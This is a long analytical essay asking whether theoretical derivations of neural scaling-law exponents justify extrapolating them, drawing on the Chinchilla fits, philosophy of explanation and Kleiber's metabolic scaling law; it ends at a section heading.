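# Whether Structural Derivations of Scaling Exponents License the Extrapolation of Neural Scaling Laws

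## What is a neural scaling law, and what does extending one assume?

A neural scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on such laws, most of them about language models, and found that 45 described the trend with a power law. Developers fit the formula to small, cheap runs and use it to plan an expensive one that they can usually afford only once. Forecasters use it to estimate how well models will perform at scales nobody has tried. Both uses extend the formula beyond the range of the runs it was fitted to, and the survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude it can be extended and remain accurate.

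Theorists have tried to derive the slopes of these laws from the structure of the data or the design of the network. A successful derivation may seem to justify extrapolating a law further than the training runs alone would. To judge whether it does, we need to look carefully at what the formula contains.

### Loss, scale and the straight line

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, so a model that gave the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one that gave it a tenth has a loss of 2.30. The loss in a scaling law is the average over a large body of text, also known as the cross-entropy. Perplexity is $e$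 raised to this loss. A loss of 1.94 gives a perplexity of about 7, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

AI companies watch this number closely. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a metric for comparing developers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that it can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. The number does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A scaling law for loss therefore describes text prediction, and forecasting what a finished product can do requires a further step.

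Three quantities measure scale. $N$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. $D$ is the number of training tokens. $C$ is compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimated as $C \approx 6ND$ in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass through the network uses two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the parameters, uses about four.

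A power law has the form $y = k\,x^{-\alpha}$. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\log y = \log k - \alpha \log x,$$

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The exponent $\alpha$ is the steepness of the line and the coefficient $k$ sets its height. Every doubling of $x$ multiplies $y$ by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$, wherever on the line the doubling happens, and this is why the line looks so easy to continue. Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.076 for parameters, so that doubling the size of a model left 95 percent of the loss. Their formula had no constant term and would have carried the loss to zero at infinite size. They pointed out themselves that the curve had to flatten before then, although they saw no sign of it in their runs.

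### The Chinchilla formula and its refit

The best-known law with a constant term comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 transformers, the network design behind most language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Those spans are the fitted range of the law. To the final losses they fitted

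$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

and published $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The law goes by the name of Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it.

$E$ is the floor, or irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even an ideal predictor would have this much loss per token. The term in $N$ is the loss added by using a finite network, and the term in $D$ is the loss added by training on finite data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the only part that more scale removes.

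With a floor in the formula, only the reducible loss follows a straight line on a log-log plot, and only when one of the two penalties dominates. Under the published constants and with unlimited data, the slope of $\log L$ against $\log N$ is 0.107 at 100 million parameters, 0.059 at a billion and 0.030 at ten billion, although $\alpha$ is 0.34 throughout. Reading the exponent off a plot therefore requires first subtracting the floor, which no run has reached.

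Estimates of the floor and the exponent depend on each other, because a higher floor with a steeper descent can pass through much the same points as a lower floor with a gentler one. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original data points from a published figure, reading each loss from the colour of a dot, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to 240 of them. They got $E = 1.82$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 0.37$. The parameter exponent hardly changed, but the data exponent rose from 0.28 to about 0.37, and the floor rose with it.

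Two mistakes in the original work account for most of the difference. First, Hoffmann's team rounded the data exponent from 0.2849, the value in the 2022 paper's source files, to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens. Second, they averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the fitting objective so small that the optimizer stopped before finding the best constants. The team has confirmed this second mistake. It also explains their implausibly narrow error bars, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

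The refit's estimates are also uncertain. The standard error on $B$ is 1,293, more than half the estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues also excluded five runs that had very little data for their model size and unusually high losses. Including them raises the data exponent from 0.37 to 0.45 and the floor from 1.82 to 1.89. I don't think this is a reason to prefer the old constants, which fit the data clearly worse, but when five of 245 runs can change the estimates this much, matching them is a weak test of any theory.

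### A worked example

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the published constants, the penalty for finite size is $406.4/(7\times10^{10})^{0.34} = 0.083$ and the penalty for finite data is $410.7/(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28} = 0.163$. Adding the floor gives a loss of 1.94 nats per token.

Applying the fit to Chinchilla already extends it, because Chinchilla is four times as large as the largest model in the fit and was trained on almost three times as many tokens. Its training compute, about $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, is nearly 200 times the largest of the nine fixed budgets at which Hoffmann and colleagues compared models of different sizes.

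A run with 10 trillion parameters and 200 trillion tokens would be far outside the range, and close to the largest case for which Hoffmann and colleagues projected a budget. It would use $1.2\times10^{28}$ FLOP. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$, according to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). At this scale the size penalty falls to 0.015 and the data penalty to 0.041, for a predicted loss of 1.75.

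The other sets of constants give different answers, and the table adds two runs from inside the fitted range for comparison.

| Parameters and tokens | Published constants | Same fit, unrounded | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 2.580 | 2.531 | 2.530 |
| 10 billion, 200 billion | 2.133 | 2.106 | 2.131 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| 10 trillion, 200 trillion | 1.746 | 1.744 | 1.844 |

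At a billion parameters, the unrounded original fit and the refit agree to the third decimal. At 10 trillion, they differ by 0.10, which is more than the reducible loss remaining on either fit (0.05 on one and 0.03 on the other). The refitted floor of 1.82 is higher than the total loss that the published constants predict for the largest run. If the refit is right, no model trained on this kind of text will reach a loss of 1.75, whatever its size.

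### What an extension takes for granted

Extending the formula from 16 billion parameters to 10 trillion assumes that its form still holds, that the exponents and coefficients keep their values, that the floor is known, and that the data and training method stay comparable. These assumptions can fail separately, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

Hoffmann and colleagues justified the form by splitting the loss into the loss of an ideal predictor, the loss added by a network's limited size, and the loss added by a limited amount of training. The split holds by definition, but it doesn't imply that each added part is a pure power law or that the two added parts never interact. The earlier formula of Kaplan and colleagues did let them interact. The Chinchilla runs also gave reason for caution. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted straight lines separately to the first, middle and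 last third of the points with the lowest loss for their compute, the lines led to different projections. They left this curvature for future work.

A fitted exponent depends on how parameters are counted as well as on the network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) showed this by deliberately corrupting the parameter counts and fitting the law again. Multiplying every count by a constant $c$ changes the coefficient from $A$ to $Ac^{\alpha}$ but leaves the exponent unchanged. Adding a constant to every count does change the exponent, because the same addition matters a lot to a small model and very little to a large one. Additions between minus 40 million and plus 40 million parameters moved the fitted $\alpha$ from 0.20 to 0.48. This kind of error is realistic, since researchers disagree about whether to count the embedding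 parameters (the table that turns tokens into vectors), and that choice contributed to the disagreement between the 2020 and 2022 laws.

The error from a wrong exponent grows with the distance extrapolated, whereas a wrong coefficient misstates its penalty by the same percentage at every scale. But coefficients carry over less well from one setup to another. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants setting the height of their lines depend on the vocabulary and tokenization, and have no fundamental meaning. If a developer changes the tokenizer partway through a series of models, the later models fall on a different line from the earlier ones.

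The floor matters more than any other term in forecasts of total loss at very large scale. In the 10-trillion-parameter example, it makes up 97 percent of the predicted loss with the published constants and 99 percent with the refit. It is also the term least directly observed. The two fits estimate it at 1.69 and 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03 on the second, and nobody has an independent measurement precise enough to choose between them.

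Of these assumptions, a long extension is most likely to break comparability, because keeping it may be physically impossible. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to runs that used less than one full pass over the data. The shares and pass counts they list for each source imply a corpus of roughly 2.4 trillion tokens. A run of 200 trillion tokens would need more than eighty passes over that corpus or a great deal of other text, and either would make it a different experiment. Training methods also change over time. Chinchilla, for example, used a different optimizer from the earlier Gopher.

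The same drift makes trends over time a poor check on trends over scale. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed body of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. They plot loss against release date, and compute, data and design can all change from one model to the next, so the faster decline could occur whether or not the exponent changed.

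A fit alone settles none of this. It describes the loss between 70 million and 16 billion parameters under one training recipe, and smooth curves that match the loss over that range can diverge at larger scales. A structural derivation is supposed to explain the slope by deducing the exponent from some feature of the data, the task or the network, without using the loss curve. If the deduction is sound and the feature persists at larger scale, the exponent should persist too. The coefficients and the loss floor would normally still come from the fit.

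Earlier mathematics on two-layer networks led Hoffmann and colleagues to expect a size exponent of one half and a data exponent of at most one half. They measured 0.34 and 0.28, and used the measured values. *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) calls the laws still "largely empirical" but argues on general grounds that both exponents should be one third, which is closer to the measurements. It counts both the published data exponent of 0.28 and the refitted value of 0.37 as close to that prediction. Both may be close, but a prediction that agrees with two such different fits gets little support from either. Using the derivation to support a forecast at 10 trillion parameters therefore requires other evidence that its premises are true and remain true up to that scale. Without that evidence, the derivation may only redescribe a slope already measured in the training runs.

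## When does a derivation explain a regularity, and does that support prediction?

A deduction can be valid and start from true premises without explaining its conclusion. Philosophers of science came to accept this through the failures of a model of explanation that Carl Hempel defended in the mid-twentieth century. On Hempel's model, you explain an outcome by deducing it from a law of nature and the starting conditions, which shows that it was to be expected. By that standard, almost any correct derivation of a scaling exponent would explain the exponent.

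### Deduction and dependence

James Woodward's *Explanation* reviews counterexamples to the idea that deducing a fact from a law or true generalization explains it. You can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and that explains the shadow. You can also use the same laws to deduce the pole's height from its shadow, but the shadow is not why the pole is that tall. Similarly, it follows from the true generalization that no man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant that a particular man who takes them will not, but the pills are not the reason. It also explains little to say that an animal is white because it is a polar bear and all polar bears are white. Woodward wrote that most scientists regard such classifications as "merely descriptive".

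Compare the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. By Coulomb's law, the field of a single point of charge falls with the square of the distance. Adding up the contributions of all the points along an infinitely long wire gives

$$E(r)=\frac{\lambda}{4\pi\varepsilon_0}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{r\,dz}{(r^2+z^2)^{3/2}}=\frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0\,r},$$

where $\lambda$ is the charge per metre, $r$ the distance from the wire, $z$ the position along it and $\varepsilon_0$ a constant of nature. The field falls as the first power of distance. The derivation also gives the field for other arrangements. Doubling the charge per metre doubles the field. Gathering the charge into a point changes the exponent from 1 to 2, and spreading it over an endless flat sheet changes the exponent to 0, so that the field does not weaken with distance at all.

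On Woodward's account, this extra information makes the derivation explanatory because it answers what-if questions about how the outcome would differ if the cited factors were different. The raven argument doesn't show what would have made the bird another colour. A derivation of a scaling exponent passes the test if it shows how the exponent would change with different data, tasks or networks. Deducing one language model's exponent from the observation that language models generally have an exponent near one third fails for the same reason as the raven argument, since it doesn't show what would change the exponent.

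### Interventions and the range of invariance

Some true what-if statements do not explain. A falling barometer reading usually precedes a storm but does not cause it, since low atmospheric pressure causes both. To exclude such cases, Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, defined an intervention as an idealized experimental change to one variable $X$, made to see whether another variable $Y$ responds. The intervention must change $X$, and the relation under test must predict that $Y$ will change as a result. It may affect $Y$ only through $X$, and it must not be correlated with any other cause of $Y$.

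A drug trial in which patients know that they are getting the drug fails to meet these conditions, because hope may help them recover, apart from any effect of the drug. A trial that gives the drug to the healthier patients also fails. For the barometer, Woodward imagined choosing a reading with a random number generator and driving a nail through the dial to hold it there. This would not affect the storms, so the reading does not explain them. A natural event that meets the conditions also counts as an intervention.

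A relation is invariant if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on its own variables, and its range of invariance is the set of changes under which it holds. According to Hooke's law, the force of a spring is proportional to its extension. The proportionality fails if you pull the spring so far that the metal deforms permanently, but the law still explains the force at modest extensions. Woodward made this point about laws in general, because philosophers had often required that a law have no exceptions. The ideal gas law fails at very high pressures and Maxwell's equations fail where quantum effects matter, but physicists explain a great deal with both.

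He also distinguished the range of invariance from scope, which is the number of different systems a generalization describes. A law that described a single spring could hold over a wide range of extensions, and finding a thousand more springs that obeyed it would not widen that range. People often miss this distinction when they argue from how widespread neural scaling laws are. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, noted that power laws appear in vision, audio and language, across nearly all network designs. This is evidence of scope, and it shows that the pattern isn't caused by one laboratory's setup, but it is only weak evidence about large networks if all the networks studied are small.

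By Woodward's standard, a fitted scaling law explains something. A developer can intervene on the number of parameters by training a larger network on the same data, and within the fitted range the loss falls by about the predicted amount. The intervention is not clean if the larger network also gets a better-tuned learning rate, because the tuning then causes part of the fall. A trend over time does not explain by this standard. Khalifa, Doble and Millson's *Counterfactuals and Explanatory Pluralism* uses Moore's law as its example, in a version where the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year and a half. Nobody can intervene on the year while leaving engineering alone, and the year only correlates with whatever produces better chips. The plots of loss against release date fail to explain for the same reason.

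A fitted law gives a shallow explanation, though. Woodward borrowed an illustration from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined a man measuring how a car's top speed depends on the pressure on the accelerator. On a flat, dry road, the measurements might give a very accurate formula. The formula would fail on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic had cleaned the spark plugs, and it wouldn't explain how the car works. The engineering principles behind the car would still hold after all those changes. Woodward concluded that relations with a wider range of invariance generally give deeper explanations.

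This is the best philosophical reason for expecting a derivation to help with extrapolation. If structural theories stand to fitted curves as engineering stands to the accelerator formula, they should hold over more ground. Gases show how that can work. The van der Waals equation for one mole,

$$\left(P+\frac{a}{V^2}\right)(V-b)=RT,$$

adds the attraction between molecules ($a$) and their own volume ($b$) to the ideal gas law. Using standard constants for carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the two equations agree to within half a percent when a mole fills 25 litres. Compressed to a quarter of a litre, the gas has a pressure of about 100 bar by the ideal law and 62 by the fuller one. The fuller equation shows where the simpler one fails because it contains the terms that the simpler one leaves out. A derivation that sets those terms to zero at the start has no such advantage, however rigorous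 the rest of it may be.

### Explanations without causes

Many derivations of scaling exponents rely on mathematical facts, such as the dimension of a space or the shape of a distribution, and it is unclear what it would mean to intervene on these. Several philosophers have therefore kept Woodward's what-if questions but dropped the requirement that the answers describe causes. Juha Saatsi and Mark Pexton, for instance, argued for this using an explanation of Kleiber's law, which relates animals' metabolism to their mass. Alexander Reutlinger proposed three requirements for any explanation, causal or not: the premises and conclusion are at least approximately true, the premises entail the conclusion or its probability, and the conclusion would have been different under some possible change to the conditions.

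*Explanatory Abstractions* (Jansson and Saatsi, 2017) develops the idea with the example of a mother who cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. She fails because 23 is not divisible by three, not because of any law of physics. The explanation works because it also shows when she would have succeeded, for example with 21 or 24 strawberries.

Without appealing to causal interventions, it is hard to say which way an explanation runs. The period of a simple pendulum is $T \approx 2\pi\sqrt{l/g}$, where $l$ is its length and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so a pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds to swing back and forth. The length explains the period and not the reverse, even though you can equally well deduce the length from the period, and the length would have been different if the period had been different. Woodward's account gets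 the direction right because on Earth you can change the period only by changing something like the length.

For non-causal cases, Jansson and Saatsi proposed a substitute. Fixing the number of strawberries at 23 settles whether three children can share them equally, but learning that they cannot does not settle the number. Whether the children can share equally therefore depends on the number, and not the reverse. This works because many numbers lead to the same result. It would not work for the pendulum, because each period corresponds to exactly one length when gravity is fixed. Nor would it work for a theory that ties the exponent to the data's intrinsic dimension (the number of independent directions in which the data vary) by a one-to-one formula, since one could calculate either from the other. To establish a direction there, experimenters have to change the data and see whether the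 exponent changes too, which they can do with artificial data.

Khalifa and colleagues doubt that any repair of this kind will cover every explanation. Moore's law meets all three of Reutlinger's conditions but explains nothing, so the conditions are too weak. Keeping Woodward's rules for interventions while removing the word "cause" would exclude Moore's law, but it would also exclude good explanations of a whole by its parts. For example, a team may solve problems well because its members are clever. Removing the cleverest member changes the membership and the team's ability in the same act, so it does not affect the ability only through the membership. Relaxing the rules to allow such explanations would also allow the claim that ice cream explains murder, when hot weather raises both.

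That dilemma matters for some theories of scaling. A model's loss is an average over many kinds of prediction, and a theory that explains the loss by how often each kind occurs explains a whole by its parts. Changing the frequencies changes the average by arithmetic. The theory may still be right, but a shift in the loss after a shift in the frequencies is weak evidence for anything it claims about learning.

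Their other objection is that some explanations support what-if statements only incidentally. At any moment, some pair of opposite points on the equator have the same temperature. Take the temperature at each point minus the temperature at the opposite point. If this difference is positive at one point, it is negative at the opposite one, and because temperature varies continuously, the difference must be zero somewhere between, so an equal pair has to exist. Khalifa and colleagues argue that asking what would happen if temperature were discontinuous adds only puzzles, since the laws governing heat would have to be false. They may well be right, but their example also extends to a planet a thousand times larger, because the proof doesn't depend on size and its one physical premise, continuity, would still hold. Whether an explanation extends to larger systems therefore seems to be a separate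 question from whether it answers what-if questions.

### Showing which details do not matter

A rival account starts from this kind of independence. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice hold that some explanations work by showing that most of a system's details make no difference to its behaviour. A standard example from the physics of phase transitions is itself about exponents. Below a critical temperature, a fluid can exist as liquid and vapour together, with different densities. As the temperature rises towards the critical value, the difference in density shrinks as a power of the remaining temperature gap. Chemically different fluids share the same exponent, and so do some magnets, with magnetization in place of the density difference. Physicists call a set of systems with the same exponents a universality class.

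The explanation uses a method called the renormalization group. A physicist describes the interactions among a system's components, groups neighbouring components into blocks, rewrites the description in terms of the blocks and rescales it to resemble the original. Repeating these steps discards detail. Descriptions of very different materials end up at the same point, and the shared exponents follow from how the descriptions change near it. Only a few features, such as the system's symmetry and number of spatial dimensions, affect the exponents.

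Jansson and Saatsi counted Batterman and Rice among those who look for explanatory power in independence, although they aimed their detailed arguments at Christopher Pincock and Marc Lange. They reply by holding independence fixed and varying what we know about dependence. Suppose a mother fails to share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children, and you know only that this is mathematically impossible. That fact holds whatever strawberries are made of, but it hardly explains her failure. Learning that 24 would have worked gives a thin explanation, and knowing the general rule for division gives a good one. The result was fully independent of physical detail throughout, so the improvement must come from the information about dependence.

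Khalifa and colleagues reply that this answers only one of two questions about phase transitions. The first is why certain materials share an exponent. They do so because they share a dimension and a symmetry, and the exponent would differ if the dimension did. The second is why nothing else matters, which physicists answer by showing that other changes have no effect. Sullivan (2019), in *Universality caused*, disputes a separate claim, that these explanations are non-causal because they ignore causal detail. She argues that the reasons philosophers have given for this claim are inadequate.

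On explanation, Jansson and Saatsi seem to have the stronger argument about the strawberries, while the phase-transition case remains open. But information about what makes no difference, which Batterman and Rice emphasize, is particularly useful to a forecaster, because extending a scaling law requires knowing that making the network larger doesn't change the exponent. A renormalization argument does not automatically establish this. It shows that the exponent is insensitive to the changes the argument covers, and only close to the critical temperature. Someone would still have to show that growth in model size is one of those changes.

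### Changed structure and changed scale

"What if the structure were different?" and "what if the same system were larger?" are separate questions, and a derivation can answer the former perfectly while giving a wrong answer to the latter. The charged wire makes this concrete. Real wires have ends. For a wire of length $L$, the same sum gives, at a distance $r$ from its midpoint,

$$E(r)=\frac{\lambda}{2\pi\varepsilon_0\,r}\cdot\frac{L/2}{\sqrt{r^2+(L/2)^2}}.$$

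Close to the wire, the additional factor is almost exactly one. Far away, the wire looks like a point and the exponent becomes 2. The table shows the change for a wire one metre long.

| Distance from the wire | True field divided by the infinite-wire prediction | Local exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 0.9998 | 1.00 |
| 10 centimetres | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 1 metre | 0.45 | 1.80 |
| 10 metres | 0.05 | 2.00 |

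Suppose an experimenter measures the field out to five centimetres. The infinite-wire derivation matches the data to within half a percent, and it does explain the exponent of 1, since the charge lies along a line and a different arrangement would have given a different exponent. But at ten metres it overstates the field twentyfold, because it omits the length of the wire. The experimenter cannot infer that length from measurements that are accurate to one percent and stop at five centimetres.

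Woodward's account allows for this. He wrote that how far a generalization reaches is typically "a separate empirical question". Explaining a system's behaviour requires knowing that the system lies inside the generalization's range of invariance, but not where that range ends. Nineteenth-century physicists explained electrical and magnetic phenomena with Maxwell's equations, though they had no idea, or the wrong idea, of where the equations fail. Geneticists explain inheritance with Mendel's rule that each of a pair of genes has an even chance of entering a sperm or egg cell, and they discovered only through observation that a gene for taillessness in house mice breaks it.

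A theory can explain the measured slope between 70 million and 16 billion parameters without holding at 10 trillion, but it has to hold at 10 trillion to forecast the loss there.

The bridges of Königsberg, a standard example in this literature, illustrate the difference between a derivation that covers only a limited set of cases and one that extends to larger systems. The city had four land masses joined by seven bridges, and no walk could cross every bridge exactly once and return to its start. Jansson and Saatsi considered the rule that such a walk is possible only if every land mass has an even number of bridges, restricted to connected systems of four land masses with at most two bridges between any pair. One could establish this restricted rule by trying all the cases. It explains, though not deeply, why Königsberg has no such walk, but it does not cover a city with five islands. Graph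 theory, the mathematics of networks, proves the rule for connected systems of any size. The proof extends because none of its premises concerns size, and anyone can check the remaining premise for a larger city by counting its bridges.

Woodward draws a related distinction between what would happen to the same object if it changed and what happens in another object. This distinction is harder to apply to neural networks. To go from 16 billion parameters to 10 trillion, a developer trains a new network, usually on more text and often with a revised design, rather than enlarging the old one. Jansson and Saatsi allow the "same object" to be a kind of system, such as simple pendulums in general, so the larger network can count as the same system changed in scale, but only if the recipe that defines the kind stays the same.

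### From explanation to forecast

For a derivation to carry a power law beyond its fitted range, three further things have to be true:

1. **Truth.** The premises are true of the actual data, network and training method, and not just of a simplified model of them.
2. **Persistence.** They remain true at the larger scale.
3. **Dominance.** The term whose exponent the theory derives still accounts for most of the change in loss at that scale.

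The infinite-wire formula fails on persistence. Its premise, that the wire is very long compared with the distance, is nearly true at a centimetre and false at ten metres. The premises must also be true, because a formula can give the right exponent from false premises, and then there is no reason to expect it to keep doing so. Truth comes in degrees, and a premise that is off by one percent may be harmless within the fitted range but cause large errors far outside it, as the assumption about the wire's length does.

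A derivation normally concerns a single term, so it is easy to overlook whether that term dominates. When several decreasing power laws add up, the one with the smallest exponent eventually dominates, however small its coefficient. For example, the true loss might contain an unnoticed term that contributes 0.02 nats at a billion parameters and falls with an exponent of 0.05. At that size it would be about 6 percent of the size penalty in the published Chinchilla formula. It would change by only 0.005 nats across the whole fitted range, so fitting would assign most of it to the floor. At 10 trillion parameters it would contribute 0.013 nats, against 0.015 for the term with the known exponent. A theorist could derive that known exponent correctly and still give the wrong slope at that scale. To rule this out, the theorist has to show that there is no slower-falling term, which is a much stronger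 claim than that the derived term exists.

Some derivations support extrapolation better because they are exact in the limit of large scale. For example, the inverse-square law for a charged wire is inaccurate near the wire but improves with distance. If a theorist proves that the loss approaches a power law as networks and data grow without bound, the proof also establishes that the power law dominates at large scale, and extrapolation moves towards the region where the theory is most accurate. The theorist still has to show how large is large enough, and the proof's premises must continue to hold as scale increases. Theories that hold only while some quantity remains small, such as the distance relative to the wire's length, become less accurate as they are extended.

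The value of a derived exponent also depends on the question. At 10 trillion parameters, the floor makes up nearly all of the predicted loss. An error of 0.03 in the size exponent, extrapolated from 16 billion parameters, would change the total by only about 0.003 nats, so knowing the exponent exactly would barely improve a forecast of total loss. It would help more in choosing a model size. Under the Chinchilla formula, the best number of parameters for a compute budget $C$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, which does not depend on the floor. For a budget 20,000 times larger, the published exponents give a model about 90 times larger, and the refitted ones give a model about 160 times larger. A sound derivation of both exponents could settle which is right.

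### Checking the premises apart from the curve

There is a serious argument that derivations help even though none of the three conditions holds automatically. The only evidence for a bare fit is the loss curve. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin treat the claim that loss falls as a power of compute as a bare empirical regularity. The claim is falsifiable, because the curve could flatten, but the only way to find out whether it will flatten at a larger scale is to train larger models. A derivation lets researchers test its premises instead. If the exponent depends on the statistics of text, they can measure those statistics without training a model, and on far more text than any existing model was trained on.

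The argument is sound within its limits, but its strength depends on two things. The first is when the theorist fixed the premises. Theorists usually know the measured exponent before they start, and the data have many measurable properties, so someone who tries enough of them will find one that gives the known value of one third. The check is independent only if the theorist chooses the property, the method of measuring it and the formula linking it to the exponent without adjusting any of them to fit the loss curve. A better check is to predict how the exponent will differ on data where nobody has measured it.

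It also matters whether the premises are about data or about learning. Researchers can check premises about data at large scale. Premises about learning, such as that training finds nearly the best network of a given size or that networks learn common patterns before rare ones, concern networks that do not exist yet. Researchers can verify these premises in small networks, but applying the result to large ones is the same kind of extrapolation that the derivation was supposed to justify.

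The philosopher Daniel Steel named this difficulty the extrapolator's circle, in a book about inferences from animals to humans and from pilot studies to whole populations. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviews the book with language model research in mind and explains the problem. Extrapolating from a model system is worthwhile only when you cannot study the target directly. To justify it, you need to know that the two are alike in the ways that matter, but if you knew the target that well, you would not need the model system. The default alternative, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that results carry over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Extending a fitted scaling law with no theory behind it is simple induction. Trott objects that this approach makes extrapolation easiest to justify where people know least. Steel objects that it gives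 no guidance once people suspect that the two systems differ.

Steel's solution is to compare the two systems only at the stages where they are likely to differ. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause liver cancer in rats, but tests did not find the same effect in mice. To decide which animal was the better model for humans, researchers compared how the three species process the poison. An early stage of metabolism was similar in all of them, but at a later stage mice detoxified the poison very effectively while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better model. Human cells in a dish were enough for this comparison, so nobody had to be given aflatoxin. *Models and mechanisms* proposes the same method and adds that any account of extrapolation must explain how an inference can be justified even when the model and the target differ in relevant ways.

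The method also applies to neural scaling laws, though less well. A structural derivation provides a list of stages to compare, which a fitted curve does not. Researchers can compare the stages that concern data, since the additional text either exists or comes from a process they can sample. They can also check whether a premise about learning drifts between 100 million and 10 billion parameters. If it does, it is unreliable at 10 trillion. But they cannot examine a piece of the 10-trillion-parameter network before anyone trains it, as the aflatoxin researchers could examine human cells in a dish. The aflatoxin researchers also had some evidence about the outcome itself, because exposed people were already known to develop cancer more often. For a forecast of loss at an untried scale, no such evidence is available until the run has begun, and by then the developer has already committed much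 of the money that the forecast was meant to justify spending.

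## What happened to the derived exponent for metabolism?

Biologists have already tested a derived exponent against measurements on organisms of almost every size. The exponent belongs to Kleiber's law, which relates an animal's basal metabolic rate $B$, the power it uses while resting and fasting, to its body mass $M$:

$$B = B_0\,M^{3/4}.$$

The coefficient $B_0$ is measured. If one animal weighs 16 times as much as another, the law predicts that its metabolic rate is eight times as high, so each gram of the larger animal uses half as much power. Max Kleiber found the relation in 1932 from data on 13 species of mammals. *The contribution of metabolic theory to ecology* (Clarke, 2025) reports that many early datasets gave an exponent of about 0.73, and that Kleiber later suggested rounding it to 0.75 to make slide-rule calculations easier.

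An older theory gave an exponent of 2/3, because a warm animal loses heat through its surface, and among bodies of the same shape surface area grows as the 2/3 power of volume. But physiologists kept finding steeper slopes, including in cold-blooded animals, where heat loss should not matter. For decades, biologists used 3/4 without a theory to support it.

### From blood vessels to three quarters

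West, Brown and Enquist (1997) derived an exponent for metabolism in *A general model for the origin of allometric scaling laws in biology*. They proposed that an animal can burn fuel only as fast as its blood vessels bring oxygen and nutrients to its cells. They assumed that the vessels supply the whole body, that the capillaries at the ends of the network are the same size in every species, and that evolution has minimized the energy an animal uses to pump blood. Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008) later spelled out the full derivation in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*. It needs eight assumptions in all.

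Level 0 of the network is the vessel leaving the heart, and level $m$ is the capillaries. Each vessel splits into $n$ smaller ones, so level $k$ has $n^k$ vessels and the animal has $Q=n^m$ capillaries.

The lengths follow from the assumption that the network fills the body. A vessel of length $l_k$ serves a region with a volume of roughly $l_k^3$. At every level these regions have to add up to the same body, so $n^k l_k^3$ is constant and

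$$\frac{l_{k+1}}{l_k}=n^{-1/3}.$$

If every vessel splits in two, each branch is 79 percent as long as its parent.

The radii follow from saving energy. The heart pumps in pulses, and a pulse loses energy if part of it reflects back from a fork. In large vessels the reflection disappears when the branches together have the same cross-section as their parent, which means that $n\,r_{k+1}^2=r_k^2$ and

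$$\frac{r_{k+1}}{r_k}=n^{-1/2}.$$

A vessel's volume is proportional to its length times the square of its radius. One level further from the heart there are $n$ times as many vessels, each with $n^{-1/3}$ of the length and $n^{-1}$ of the squared radius, so the level as a whole holds $n^{-1/3}$ as much blood. Counting back from the capillaries, each level therefore holds $n^{1/3}$ times as much as the one after it. If one capillary has volume $v$, the total is

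$$V = Qv\left(1+n^{1/3}+n^{2/3}+\dots+n^{m/3}\right).$$

In a very large network the sum is nearly proportional to its last term, $n^{m/3}$, which equals $Q^{1/3}$. Blood volume then grows as $Q^{4/3}$.

Two more assumptions connect this to Kleiber's law. The first is that blood makes up a fixed share of body mass, so $M$ is proportional to $V$. The second is that every capillary delivers at the same rate, so $B$ is proportional to $Q$. Mass therefore grows as $B^{4/3}$, which means metabolic rate grows as $M^{3/4}$. A larger body needs longer and wider blood vessels, so it carries more blood for each capillary. An animal with eight times as many capillaries has 16 times as much blood.

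The same steps work in $d$ dimensions. A vessel then serves a region of size $l^d$, the length ratio becomes $n^{-1/d}$, and blood volume grows as $Q^{1+1/d}$. The exponent for metabolism is

$$\frac{1}{1+1/d}=\frac{d}{d+1},$$

or 3/4 in three dimensions and 2/3 in two.

### What if animals were flat?

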